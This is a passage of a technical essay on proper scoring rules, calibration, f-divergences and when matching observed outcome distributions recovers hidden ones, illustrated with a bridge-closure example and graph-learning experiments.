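Minimizing the expected value of a strictly proper score recovers the true distribution if the set of candidate models includes it. Otherwise, as Dawid, Musio and Ventura (2014) explain in *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference*, the best fit is the model with the smallest divergence from the truth, and that model may not be calibrated.

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with logistic regression, which turns an input x into a probability along an S-shaped curve. In half of the cases, the event does not happen and x is spread evenly from −3 to 1. In the other half, it happens and x is spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of the event is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1. The curve with the lowest expected log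 score gives a probability of about 0.75 at x = 0.75, where the true probability is 0.5. Logistic regression can also produce a constant forecast of 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated but has a worse log score.

For any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if it is locally optimal in the sense that no relabeling of its forecasts lowers its expected loss. Relabeling means changing the forecasts without looking at the input again, for instance by replacing every forecast of 0.9 with 0.7. If events with a forecast of 0.9 happen 70 percent of the time, this change lowers the expected loss. If every forecast already matches how often the event happens when that forecast is made, no relabeling can lower the expected loss, because the loss is proper.

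Real models are at best approximately calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version with error bounds. For squared loss, they allow only relabelings of the form v → v + η(v), where η has a slope of at most 1 in either direction. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected loss that such a relabeling can achieve. They compare it with the smooth calibration error, which is the largest value of

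E[(y − f(x)) η(f(x))]

where f(x) is the forecast and η ranges over functions with slopes and values between −1 and 1. The two quantities satisfy

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

A constant forecast of 0.9 on the bridge has a smooth calibration error of 0.2. Changing the forecast to 0.7 lowers the expected squared loss from 0.25 to 0.21, a reduction of 0.04, which is the square of the calibration error.

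The result concerns calibration in the frequency sense, which is weaker than recovering P(y | x). If an event occurs 70% of the time, a constant forecast of 0.7 has a calibration gap of zero even if it ignores an available tide table.

Some training methods guarantee a small gap. Suppose training minimizes squared loss plus λ times a measure of the model's complexity, the set of models includes every relabeled version of its members, and relabeling adds at most 1 to the complexity. Then no relabeling of the final model can reduce the loss by more than λ, because otherwise training would have chosen the relabeled version. The smooth calibration error is therefore at most √λ. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that large neural networks come close to meeting these conditions because a few extra layers can carry out a relabeling, but they present this as an intuition, not a theorem. The networks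 also need to be near-optimal on new data. Older image classifiers that fitted small training sets perfectly did not meet that requirement and were often badly calibrated.

Later work extends the result in three directions. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) replaces the average over the true distribution with a finite sample, and the abstract complexity measure with a standard penalty on the size of the fitted function. The smooth calibration error on the training data is at most √(λ + e), where λ is the weight on the penalty and e measures how far from the optimum training stopped. On new data, the bound has two more terms, one for the richness of the set of models and one that shrinks as the sample grows. The proof still requires the set to include relabeled versions of its members. For the kernel methods they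 study, this holds with one particular kernel and a single numerical input. It generally fails with several inputs, and for that case they prove a guarantee that improves more slowly with the amount of data.

Forecasts with a small smooth calibration error can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose a model forecasts 0.49 on half of all mornings, when the bridge is always open, and 0.51 on the other half, when it is always shut. The smooth calibration error is only about 0.005, because η cannot change much between 0.49 and 0.51. But a driver who heads for the bridge whenever the forecast exceeds 0.5 makes the wrong choice every day. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, show that such failures can occur at any positive level of smooth calibration error. They build on an earlier remedy, adding random noise to the forecasts before acting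 on them. With uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1, the driver is wrong on 55 percent of mornings, not much worse than with a calibrated forecast of 0.5.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Many strings of text can express the same answer, and adding up their probabilities gives a distribution over answers, by the same push-forward calculation as for journey times. They prove that a model's confidence in its most likely answer is calibrated exactly when no adjustment to its string probabilities, within a certain family, would lower its loss. They conjecture that ordinary training reaches that point, and give partial proofs. The conjecture fits their experiments, in which models trained only to predict text were reliably calibrated when they answered directly, but not when they reasoned step by step first.

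### Finite data and recalibration

On a finite record, the Brier and log scores are both lowest when the forecast probability equals the observed share of open mornings. Over 1,000 mornings, that share is typically within about 0.015 of the true probability, 0.7. Over ten mornings, there is a 3 percent chance that the bridge is open every time. The best-fitting probability is then 1, which has an infinite expected log score.

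Flexible models make such mistakes on larger data sets too. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) tracked the calibration and refinement errors of an image classifier on held-out data during training. The two errors were lowest at different times, so stopping when the total loss was lowest left both higher than necessary. One common reason is that a network that already separates its training examples can still reduce the training loss by becoming more confident. It then becomes overconfident on new images, even while it may still be getting better at telling them apart.

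Berta and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the stopping point by the refinement error and correcting the calibration afterward. They prove that the calibration error equals the loss that the best relabeling would remove, and that the refinement error equals the loss that would remain. They estimate both with temperature scaling, which multiplies the logarithms of all the probabilities by a single constant and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The constant is fitted on held-out data. For instance, a constant of about 0.39 turns a forecast of 0.9 into 0.7. The method lowered the log score on most of the larger tabular data sets they tried, but the results on small ones were less clear.

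Recalibration cannot supply information that the forecasts lack, so it cannot make up for a missing tide table.

For continuous outcomes, quantile recalibration uses the probability that each forecast assigned to values at or below the observed outcome. If 20 percent of outcomes fall below the forecasts' 10 percent quantiles, the corrected forecasts assign 20 percent probability to that region. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2025) point out in *Multivariate Latent Recalibration for Conditional Normalizing Flows* that checking several outcomes one at a time can miss how they depend on each other. Their method handles the outcomes jointly. Its target, which they call "latent calibration", is a property of their model's internal coordinates that they can check against observed outcomes, not a match with a true hidden distribution.

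### Scores that leave dependence free

Suppose that two sites each have a 50 percent chance of rain. One forecast treats rain at the two sites as independent, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 25 percent. The other gives a 50 percent chance of rain at both sites and a 50 percent chance of rain at neither. The difference matters to a match organizer who has booked both sites and needs at least one to be dry, because the chance of rain at both is 25 percent under the first forecast and 50 percent under the second.

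Adding up separate scores for each site cannot distinguish these forecasts. Both give a probability of 0.5 at each site, so both have a total Brier score of 0.5 and a total log score of 1.386 every day, whatever the weather. Dawid and colleagues call such a sum a composite score. It is always proper and often easier to compute than a score for the full joint distribution, but in this example it is not strictly proper for that distribution.

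A score for the pair does separate the forecasts. If rain is always shared, the expected log score is 0.693 for the shared forecast and 1.386 for the independent one. The energy score with β = 1 also ranks them correctly, at 0.354 and 0.427, but in other settings it can be much less sensitive to correlation. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) reports that the energy score changed by only 7 percent even when perfectly correlated variables were forecast as uncorrelated. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) describes the variogram score as a response to this weakness. The variogram score compares the forecast and observed differences between sites, but it is not strictly proper. For example, adding the same amount of rain at every site leaves all the differences unchanged.

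Someone recorded the rain at both sites, so the forecast for the pair could be scored. The driver's log records journey times but not the reason for a bridge closure. The 0.3 probability of a closure consists of 0.2 for ships and 0.1 for repairs. A model with 0.05 for ships and 0.25 for repairs gives the same forecast of journey times as a model with the correct split, so the two get the same score every morning. Only a score on the reason for the closure could separate them, and computing it would require a record of the reason or a simulator that generates it. A strictly proper score on journey times can establish that a 50-minute trip has a probability of 0.3, but not how that 0.3 divides between ships and repairs.

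## What do f-divergences measure, and when do they help?

A score on journey times cannot show that a model gives too little probability to ships and too much to repairs, but someone who knew the true probabilities could measure the error directly. Dividing each state's probability under the true distribution P by its probability under the model's distribution Q gives 0.7/0.7 = 1 for "open", 0.2/0.05 = 4 for "shut for a ship" and 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 for "shut for repairs". In a correct model every ratio would be 1. An f-divergence combines these ratios into one number.

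### Averaging a function of the ratio

The definition is

D_f(P‖Q) = Σ q f(p/q)

where the sum runs over the possible states, p and q are their probabilities under P and Q, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. (The letter is traditional. This f has nothing to do with the function that turns the state of the bridge into a journey time.) For continuous quantities, densities replace probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Information Measures*, credit the idea to three independent sources: Morimoto, Csiszár, and Ali and Silvey. Three choices of f are especially common:

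Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: f(t) = t log t, which gives Σ p log(p/q)

Total variation: f(t) = ½|t − 1|, which gives ½ Σ |p − q|

Squared Hellinger distance: f(t) = ½(√t − 1)², which gives 1 − Σ √(pq)

Total variation has the simplest meaning. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. For a bridge that is open with probability 0.7, the three divergences are:

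| Modelled probability of "open" | KL | Total variation | Squared Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.082 | 0.2 | 0.021 |
| 0.7 (true) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.154 | 0.2 | 0.033 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.3 | 0.163 |

Total variation is the same for modelled values of 0.5 and 0.9. The other two are larger for 0.9, because it understates the probability of a closure by a factor of three. KL is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that happens. It also depends on the order of its arguments, so swapping the true 0.7 and the modelled 0.9 changes it from 0.154 to 0.116.

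Jiao and colleagues give a short argument that an f-divergence is never negative. Under Q, the average of the ratio p/q is Σ q(p/q) = Σ p = 1. Because f is convex, the average of f(p/q) is at least f of the average ratio, which is f(1) = 0. Zero divergence guarantees equal distributions only if f is also strictly convex at 1, meaning that its graph bends there. If the distributions differ, the ratio is above 1 for some states and below 1 for others, since it averages 1, and the bend makes the average of f(p/q) positive. The function f(t) = max(0, t − 2) is convex but has no bend at 1. It gives zero divergence between true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and modelled probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, because neither ratio exceeds 2.

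An f-divergence depends only on the ratios between the two distributions' probabilities, not on how far apart the outcomes are. The model that allowed only 20 exact journey times, when the true ones were spread evenly between 30 and 50 minutes, had almost the best possible expected CRPS. But because those exact times have a true probability of zero, the model's total variation from the truth is 1, the maximum, and its KL divergence is infinite. An f-divergence therefore penalizes a near miss as heavily as a distant one, unlike the CRPS or the maximum mean discrepancy with a smooth kernel.

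### When no setting of the model is right

If some setting of a model's parameters reproduces the true distribution, every f-divergence whose function f is strictly convex at 1 is minimised only by such settings, so in principle a modeller can use any of them. But different divergences can favour different settings when none reproduces the true distribution.

Suppose the bridge is open with probability 0.95, and a crude model has only two settings, "always open" and "open half the time". Total variation is smaller for "always open" (0.05 against 0.45), and so is squared Hellinger distance (0.025 against 0.153). KL divergence is smaller for "open half the time", at 0.495, because it is infinite for "always open". Which setting is better depends on what the user stands to lose. A commuter who is late one day in twenty may reasonably act as if the bridge were always open, but an ambulance service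 may not.

Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, argue that the choice of divergence is a judgement for the modeller, like the choice of model. They point out that ordinary Bayesian updating in effect minimises KL divergence, and so gives great weight to rare outcomes. They fitted a normal distribution to 1,000 simulated values, drawn with probability 0.99 from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and with probability 0.01 from one with mean 5 and standard deviation 5. The KL fit widened to cover the 1 percent, and so described the other 99 percent less well. With unlimited data its standard deviation would be about 1.22, because the normal distribution closest in KL matches the mean and variance of the whole mixture. The fit based on total variation described the 99 percent well. The Hellinger fit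 was too narrow, which Jewson and colleagues attribute to its inefficiency in small samples.

Jewson and colleagues argue for total variation because it limits the loss from acting on an imperfect model. If an outcome is worth between 0 and 1 to the user, and the model is within ε of the truth in total variation, then acting on the model loses at most 2ε in expected value compared with acting on the truth. Small KL divergences and Hellinger distances also limit this loss, because total variation is at most √(KL/2) and at most √2 times the Hellinger distance. But a large KL divergence need not mean bad decisions when the stakes are bounded, as "always open" shows. Jewson and colleagues still recommend KL when rare outcomes matter or data are scarce.

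### Why only KL has a scoring rule

Waghmare and Ziegel credit a 1991 paper by Csiszár with the result that no f-divergence except KL comes from a proper scoring rule. The bridge makes it easy to see why total variation fails. Under any scoring rule, the difference between the penalties on forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 is some number a if the bridge is open and another number b if it is shut, so the average difference is

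pa + (1 − p)b

where p is the true probability of "open". Whatever the rule, this is a straight line in p.

For total variation the difference is |p − 0.9| − |p − 0.5|. It stays at 0.4 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, falls to −0.4 at p = 0.9, and then stays there. No a and b produce that shape. Squared Hellinger distance fails because it contains √p, which is curved. For KL, the terms in log p and log(1 − p) are the same for both forecasts and cancel, leaving

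p log(0.5/0.9) + (1 − p) log(0.5/0.1)

which is a straight line, and is the difference between two expected log scores. Jiao and colleagues prove the general statement for any finite number of outcomes from two upward. The order of the arguments matters here as well, since KL with the model first and the truth second contains log p in a form that does not cancel.

A forecaster can therefore compare models by KL without knowing the true distribution p, by averaging each model's log scores over the driver's recorded journeys. The forecaster can't compare them by total variation or Hellinger distance using average scores, because each depends on the ratio p/q, and p is unknown. If there are only two possible journey times and conditions stay constant, the forecaster can estimate p from how often each time occurs. That doesn't work if the outcome is continuous and conditions change every morning,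 because the forecaster then sees only one outcome for each set of conditions.

Jewson and colleagues deal with the problem by first estimating the density of the data, which they acknowledge is hard when outcomes have many components. They also discuss the density power divergence, which needs no density estimate. It comes from a proper scoring rule and is not an f-divergence. The rule is robust to outliers because it gives less weight to outcomes that are improbable under the model, though the user must choose how strongly to discount them. A modeller who wants robustness can therefore sometimes keep using a scoring rule.

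### Estimating the ratio

Another approach is to estimate the ratio itself from two samples, one of real outcomes and one of outcomes simulated from the model. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2008), in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*, use the fact that, for any positive function g of the outcome,

KL(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[log g] − E_Q[g] + 1

with equality when g is the ratio p/q. To see why, apply log t ≤ t − 1 to t = gq/p and average over P. The first average on the right needs only real outcomes and the second only simulated ones, so a computer can search for the g that makes the right-hand side largest.

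For the bridge with a modelled probability of 0.9, setting g to 1 for a 30-minute journey and 2 for a 50-minute journey gives 0.3 log 2 − 1.1 + 1 = 0.108. The true ratios, 7/9 and 3, give the full divergence, 0.154. A similar bound holds for every f-divergence. The estimate can be too low, even with unlimited data, if the set of functions searched doesn't contain the right one. If the set is too rich, the search fits chance patterns in the two samples. The ratio is harder to learn than the divergence. For suitably smooth ratios, Nguyen and colleagues show that the error in the estimated divergence can shrink as n^(−1/2) with n observations, but the error in the ratio only as n^(−α/(d + 2α)), where α measures smoothness and d is the number of components in an outcome.

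Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, do something similar with a classifier called a discriminator. It receives real and simulated outcomes in equal numbers and gives a probability that each is real. The model then adjusts its simulations to make them harder to tell apart from real outcomes. In *Generative Adversarial Nets for Robust Scatter Estimation*, Gao, Yao and Zhu (2019) show how scoring rules can be applied to the discriminator's probabilities rather than to the model's forecasts. The best probability to give is p/(p + q), and the best discriminator's advantage in score over always giving 0.5 is an f-divergence. Scoring only whether answers are right or wrong gives total variation, while a score used in boosting, a classification method, gives squared Hellinger distance. The log score gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the original GAN used.

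In the bridge example, the best discriminator calls every 50-minute journey real and every 30-minute journey simulated. It correctly labels 30 percent of the real journeys and 90 percent of the simulated ones, or 60 percent overall, so the total variation is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. A discriminator that had not learned to use journey times would score 50 percent, which would wrongly suggest that the model was perfect. This is a practical concern, because Gao and colleagues found that networks good enough to estimate the centre of a distribution may lack the power to estimate how its components vary together. Setting the model against a discriminator also complicates training, as Waghmare and Ziegel note, which is one reason to use a kernel score instead.

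### From hidden states to observations

All these methods compare distributions of outcomes. To find out what they imply about a hidden variable, let K(y | a) be the probability of observing y when the hidden state is a, and suppose that the model has the right K. Write P_A and Q_A for the true and modelled hidden distributions, and P_Y and Q_Y for the distributions of observations that they produce. The data-processing inequality states that

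D_f(P_Y‖Q_Y) ≤ D_f(P_A‖Q_A)

for every f-divergence. The proof starts from the ratio for a single observation:

P_Y(y)/Q_Y(y) = Σ w(a) P_A(a)/Q_A(a), with w(a) = Q_A(a)K(y | a)/Q_Y(y)

The weights w(a) are the model's probabilities for the hidden states given y, so they add up to 1. The ratio for y is therefore a weighted average of the ratios for the hidden states that could have produced it. Because f is convex, f of this average is at most the average of f over those ratios, with the same weights. Averaging both sides over y, with probabilities from Q_Y, gives the inequality.

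The hidden ratios are 4 for ships and 0.4 for repairs, and the model attributes one sixth of closures to ships and five sixths to repairs. The ratio for a 50-minute journey is the weighted average, 4 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 5/6 = 1, so the errors cancel. The hidden KL divergence is 0.186, but every f-divergence between the distributions of journey times is zero. Replacing KL with total variation, or the log score with a discriminator, would therefore not reveal the error.

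The inequality still gives a lower bound on hidden error. If a model has the right K, its hidden distribution is at least as far from the truth as its distribution of observations. With the wrong K, this bound can fail. A model with the correct 0.7 for the bridge but a wrong detour time of 60 minutes has no hidden error, yet its KL divergence on journey times is infinite.

Divergences from other proper scoring rules need not obey the inequality. Suppose the true probabilities of "open", "ship" and "repairs" are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a model gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The Brier divergence, which sums the squared differences, is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06. Merging the two kinds of closure raises it to 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, even though merging only discards information. KL falls slightly, from 0.085 to 0.082. Jiao and colleagues point out that the Brier divergence does obey the inequality when there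 are only two outcomes, because it is then proportional to the square of total variation. They prove that with three or more outcomes, KL is, up to a constant factor, the only divergence from a proper scoring rule that always stays the same when processing discards nothing relevant to telling the two distributions apart. *Proper Scoring and Sufficiency* (Harremoës, 2015) gives a much shorter proof.

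### A sensor that is sometimes wrong

Noise usually makes an error harder to detect, while merging states can hide it completely. Suppose the forecaster has no journey times but receives a daily report from a sensor, which gives the wrong state of the bridge 20 percent of the time. If the bridge is open with probability 0.7, the sensor reports "open" with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. If a model instead gives the bridge a 0.9 probability of being open, its predicted probability of an "open" report is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The KL divergence falls from 0.154 for the bridge to 0.035 for the reports.

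| Misreporting rate | True share of "open" reports | Modelled share | KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.154 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.073 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.035 | 0.12 |
| 40% | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

A less accurate sensor requires much more data. If the mornings are independent, the log likelihood ratio in favour of the truth grows on average by the KL divergence each morning. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 30 mornings with a perfect sensor, 133 with a 20 percent error rate and 1,400 with a 40 percent error rate. At 50 percent, the reports carry no information, so no number of mornings is enough.

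*Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) surveys limits on how much of a divergence can survive noise. For a sensor with misreporting rate δ, at most a fraction |1 − 2δ| of the total variation survives, and at most (1 − 2δ)² of the KL divergence. When δ is 20 percent, these limits are 60 percent and 36 percent. In the example, total variation keeps exactly 60 percent of its value, while KL keeps only about 22 percent. For any noise, the limit for total variation is the largest total variation between the distributions of observations that two hidden states produce, and no other f-divergence has a higher limit.

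Shrinkage can also be useful. Polyanskiy and Wu describe work by Boyen and Koller on tracking a hidden state that changes at random over time, where a computer must simplify its probabilities at every step. The random changes shrink the errors left by earlier simplifications. If each step keeps at most a fraction η of the old error and adds at most e, the total error never exceeds e/(1 − η).

### Where the rest of the divergence goes

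For KL, an exact equation accounts for what the observations leave out. The probability of a hidden state and an observation together is P(y)P(a | y), and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Averaging the log ratios gives the chain rule:

KL(P_AY‖Q_AY) = KL(P_Y‖Q_Y) + E_y[ KL(P_A|y‖Q_A|y) ]

The left side compares the joint distributions of the hidden state and the observation y. The first term on the right compares the distributions of y, and the second compares the distributions of the hidden state given y, averaged over the true distribution of y. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list the rule among the basic properties of KL, and notes from the Indian Institute of Science use it to prove the data-processing inequality.

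One can also split the joint divergence the other way, into the divergence of the hidden distributions plus the average divergence of the observation given the hidden state. If the model knows how the sensor behaves, the latter is zero, so for the sensor with a 20 percent error rate

0.154 = 0.035 + 0.119

The 0.119 measures errors in what the model infers from the reports. After a report of "shut", the true probability that the bridge is open is 0.14/0.38 = 0.37, but the model's is 0.18/0.26 = 0.69. A driver who relied on the model would head for the bridge when the detour was the better choice. After a report of "open", the true probability is 0.90 and the model's is 0.97, so the error is much smaller.

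Total variation does not add up this way. It is 0.12 for the reports and averages 0.17 for the bridge given the report, but it is 0.20 for the pair.

Training on observations with the log score lowers only the first term of the chain rule. That term is already zero for the confused closures, so the second term accounts for the entire 0.186.

The second term vanishes if each observation can come from only one hidden state, since the observation then determines the state under both the truth and the model. A one-to-one map from hidden states to observations therefore preserves every f-divergence, because it relabels the states without changing the probability ratios. A sensor that is always wrong also preserves them if the model accounts for this, because "shut" then always means "open". Journey times preserve them too when a bridge has two states with known times of 30 and 50 minutes. A modelled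 probability of 0.9 gives a KL divergence of 0.154 whether we compare journey times or bridge states.

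## When does matching the observed distribution also recover the hidden one?

If the bridge has two states with known, different journey times, a model with the right distribution of journey times must also have the right probability that the bridge is open. Manenti and colleagues prove a general version of this (Theorem 5.2) for hidden variables with any finite number of states.

### The theorem and its proof

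As before, the outcome is y = f(x, A), with no other source of randomness. The theorem also takes the hidden distribution P(A) to be the same at every input x. Training compares the modelled and true distributions of outcomes at each input, then averages over inputs:

L_dist(θ, ψ) = E_x[ Δ( P(y | x), P_θψ(y | x) ) ]

The theorem has four assumptions:

1. Some setting of the parameters reproduces the true P(A) and the true f.
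2. Δ is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal.
3. The model uses the true f.
4. There is a positive probability of drawing an input at which f is one-to-one, meaning that different hidden states give different outcomes.

Under these assumptions, if L_dist is zero, the modelled hidden distribution P_θ equals P(A), and the model's point predictions are optimal.

To prove this, note that an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if almost all of them are zero. The modelled and true distributions of outcomes therefore agree at almost every input. Their means, medians and other functionals agree too, which makes the point predictions optimal. Since the inputs at which f is one-to-one have positive probability, the distributions must agree at one of them, say x₀. There, each outcome can come from only one hidden state, so the sum that gives its probability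 has a single term. For every state a,

P(a) = P(y = f(x₀, a) | x₀) = P_θψ(y = f(x₀, a) | x₀) = P_θ(a)

The hidden distribution is the same at every input, so getting it right at x₀ means getting it right everywhere.

### What each assumption does

Suppose that on Saturdays the driver waits for ships and arrives after 45 minutes, but still takes the 50-minute detour during repairs. On other days, the journey takes 50 minutes for either kind of closure. The Saturday log distinguishes ships from repairs, and one day in seven is enough for the theorem. But if the repair crew never works at weekends, the Saturday log doesn't show how weekday closures divide between ships and repairs. The theorem rules out this case by assuming that A has the same distribution at every input. If P(A) varies with x, the same proof recovers it only at inputs where f is one-to-one.

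A single input at which each hidden state gives a different outcome can be enough if f changes continuously with x and inputs close to that one have positive probability. With finitely many hidden states, the outcomes at that input have a smallest gap between them. A small enough change in x moves every outcome by less than half this gap, so the outcomes remain distinct.

Manenti and colleagues also show that the one-to-one condition is easy to meet in a simple graph neural network, a model that computes each node's output from the nodes linked to it. Let x contain one number per node, and let each node add up its neighbors' numbers and apply a one-to-one function to the sum. If the numbers are 1, 2 and 3, a node linked to the first two has the same sum as a node linked only to the third, but if they are 1, 2 and 4, every set of neighbors has a different sum. Two different sets have equal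 sums only if x satisfies a particular linear equation. There are finitely many such equations, and each holds only on a zero-volume slice of the input space, so an input drawn from a continuous distribution almost surely satisfies none of them.

Outcomes can be distinct but very close together. In a 12-node network, a node has 4,096 possible sets of neighbors. If the 12 numbers have an average size of 1, the sums span 12 units, so consecutive sums are about 0.003 apart on average. These distances don't affect the theorem, which assumes exact outcomes and a fully known distribution.

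The assumption about f rules out equivalent descriptions. For example, a model with f(A) = 30 + 20A and a probability of 0.3 for A = 1 gives the correct distribution of journey times, but with the labels "open" and "shut" swapped.

If the model cannot represent the true hidden distribution, L_dist never reaches zero, and the best fit can mislead. Suppose the route crosses two bridges that always shut together, with probability 0.3, and each combination of open and shut bridges has its own journey time. A model that treats the bridges as independent fits best in KL divergence when it gives each one a 0.3 probability of being shut. Both probabilities are right, but the model gives a probability of 0.09 that both bridges are shut, when the true value is 0.3. Many graph models, including those in the experiments below, treat links as independent and can make the same error.

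If noise affects the outcome, several hidden states can produce the same y, and the proof no longer works, but recovery may still be possible. With finitely many states and known noise, the observed distribution determines the hidden one if no state's distribution of observations is a weighted combination of the others', with negative weights allowed. A sensor that is wrong 20 percent of the time meets this condition, but one that is wrong half the time does not.

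### Training on whole distributions

To minimize L_dist in practice, Manenti and colleagues take a recorded pair (x, y), draw several graphs A₁, …, A_M from the model, and compute the outputs ŷᵢ = f_ψ(x, Aᵢ). The loss for that pair is

average of k(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) over pairs of different draws − 2 × average of k(y, ŷᵢ)

where k is a kernel. This is twice the sample estimate of a kernel score, so lowering it on average lowers the maximum mean discrepancy. Taking k as minus the distance between two outputs gives the energy score instead or, for a single number, the CRPS.

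Training then needs the slope of this loss with respect to each parameter. For the parameters of f this is routine, because a small change in them moves every output slightly. For the link probabilities it is harder, since a sampled graph either contains a link or doesn't, and a tiny change in the link's probability usually leaves the sample as it was. The score-function method, which has nothing to do with scoring rules, uses the identity

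∇_θ E[L(A)] = E[ L(A) ∇_θ log P_θ(A) ]

The equation holds because the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. The right-hand side is an average over sampled graphs, so a computer can estimate it without differentiating through the sampling step.

These estimates can be very noisy. Suppose the model gives the bridge a 0.5 probability of being open, and the loss is 101 when the sampled state is "open" and 100 when it is "shut". Raising the probability from 0 to 1 would raise the expected loss from 100 to 101, so the true slope is 1. But the method gives 101/0.5 = 202 for an "open" sample and −100/0.5 = −200 for a "shut" one. These average to 1, but a few samples could easily point in the wrong direction. Subtracting a baseline of 100.5 from both losses first gives exactly 1 in either case, without changing the average. Manenti and colleagues use average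 kernel values as baselines. These add almost no computation because the training loop has already calculated them, and they made training roughly 50 percent faster.

Running the network once for each sampled graph takes most of the computing time. Sampling more than 16 graphs per input did not change the final accuracy.

### Results on a simulated network

To measure the error in the hidden distribution, Manenti and colleagues generated data from the same kind of 12-node network as in their 2024 experiment, in which each link appeared independently with probability 0 or 0.75. Each node had four input numbers and one output. They generated 35,000 input-output pairs and used 80 percent for training. The model had the same form as the true system but had to learn both f and the link probabilities.

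The table gives averages over repeated runs. The second column is the mean absolute error of the 144 link probabilities, and the last two columns measure point predictions.

| Training loss | Error on link probabilities | Absolute error of predictions | Squared error of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged absolute error | 0.087 | 0.270 | 0.180 |
| Averaged squared error | 0.087 | 0.293 | 0.161 |
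| Averaged absolute error, by node | 0.086 | 0.270 | 0.176 |
| Averaged squared error, by node | 0.085 | 0.295 | 0.161 |
| Evidence lower bound | 0.082 | 0.310 | 0.191 |
| Squared error of the mean | 0.025 | 0.271 | 0.161 |
| CRPS | 0.010 | 0.269 | 0.159 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.009 | 0.269 | 0.159 |
| Best achievable (estimated) | 0 | 0.267 | 0.158 |

The first five losses come from earlier work on learning graphs. The "by node" versions use each node's prediction error to adjust only that node's own links. The evidence lower bound averages the log probability of the outcome over sampled graphs and penalizes departures from a prior guess about the links. With a normal distribution around each prediction, the averaged log probability is an averaged squared error with its sign reversed, so minimizing this loss also pushes the learned distribution toward certainty. The penalty did not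 correct this, even though one of the priors Manenti and colleagues tried gave every possible link a probability of 0.75.

Training with averaged squared error gave nearly optimal forecasts, but the error on link probabilities was more than nine times as large as with the maximum mean discrepancy. These average errors understate the errors on links that sometimes occur, because they include links that never occur. For example, a model that raised every link probability of 0.75 to 1 and got the other links right would be off by 0.25 on each link that sometimes occurs, but its average error would be smaller.

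Checking a second point loss can reveal the problem, but not always. Models trained with averaged squared error had absolute errors about 10 percent above the minimum, which suggests that their medians were wrong. The model trained on the squared error of the mean was within 2 percent of the minimum on both measures, yet its link probabilities were off by 0.025 on average.

The squared error of the mean may have done fairly well because the means at many different inputs can together determine a hidden distribution when f is known. It could therefore have done worse than the last two losses only because it extracts less information from a finite data set, in which case the gap might disappear with unlimited data.

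The theorem assumes the true f, but learning f along with the links did not prevent recovery in these experiments. The method also estimated about 15,000 link probabilities in a 120-node network with an average error of 0.003.

Even with a suitable loss, how well a model recovers the hidden distribution depends on details of the training. In *Beyond Softmax* (2026), Manenti and Alippi used the same set-up with the energy score, varied the true link probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and compared formulas for turning the network's unbounded internal scores into probabilities. Average errors on link probabilities ranged from 0.008 to 0.015 with softmax, the standard formula, and from 0.002 to 0.006 with a formula based on the sine function. At a true probability of 0.75, switching from softmax to the sine-based formula cut this error from 0.0146 to 0.0043 but lowered the squared error of predictions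 by less than 1 percent, so someone comparing the two models by squared error would have had little reason to choose the better-calibrated one.

### When f is wrong

Manenti and colleagues also tested what happens when the model has the wrong f. They multiplied each parameter of the true function by a random factor, kept the altered function fixed, and trained only the link probabilities:

| Largest change to a parameter of f | Average error on link probabilities | Largest error on any link |
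|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.009 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 0.012 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.028 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 0.047 | 0.28 |

Changes of up to 20 percent did little harm. Even with changes of up to 80 percent, the average error was lower than it had been with the earlier losses and a function of the right form.

The bridge example shows how an error in f affects the hidden distribution. Suppose a model has a fixed detour time of 55 minutes instead of 50 and trains on the CRPS. If p is its probability that the bridge is open, its expected score exceeds the minimum by

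20(p − 0.7)² + 5(1 − p)²

The first term comes from the times between 30 and 50 minutes, and the second from those between 50 and 55. The sum is lowest at p = 0.76. The model overestimates the bridge's reliability, which compensates for a detour that is too long.

Manenti and colleagues saw similar compensation in the simulated network when they fixed some link probabilities at 0.25 instead of 0.75. Training raised the probabilities of other links in the same part of the network, while links elsewhere seemed unaffected. In another test, they replaced f with general-purpose graph networks of 11 different sizes, none of which could represent the true function exactly. The two smallest failed, but the other nine still recovered the link probabilities, except for nodes' links to themselves, which these networks add automatically.

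### Why real data cannot confirm the result

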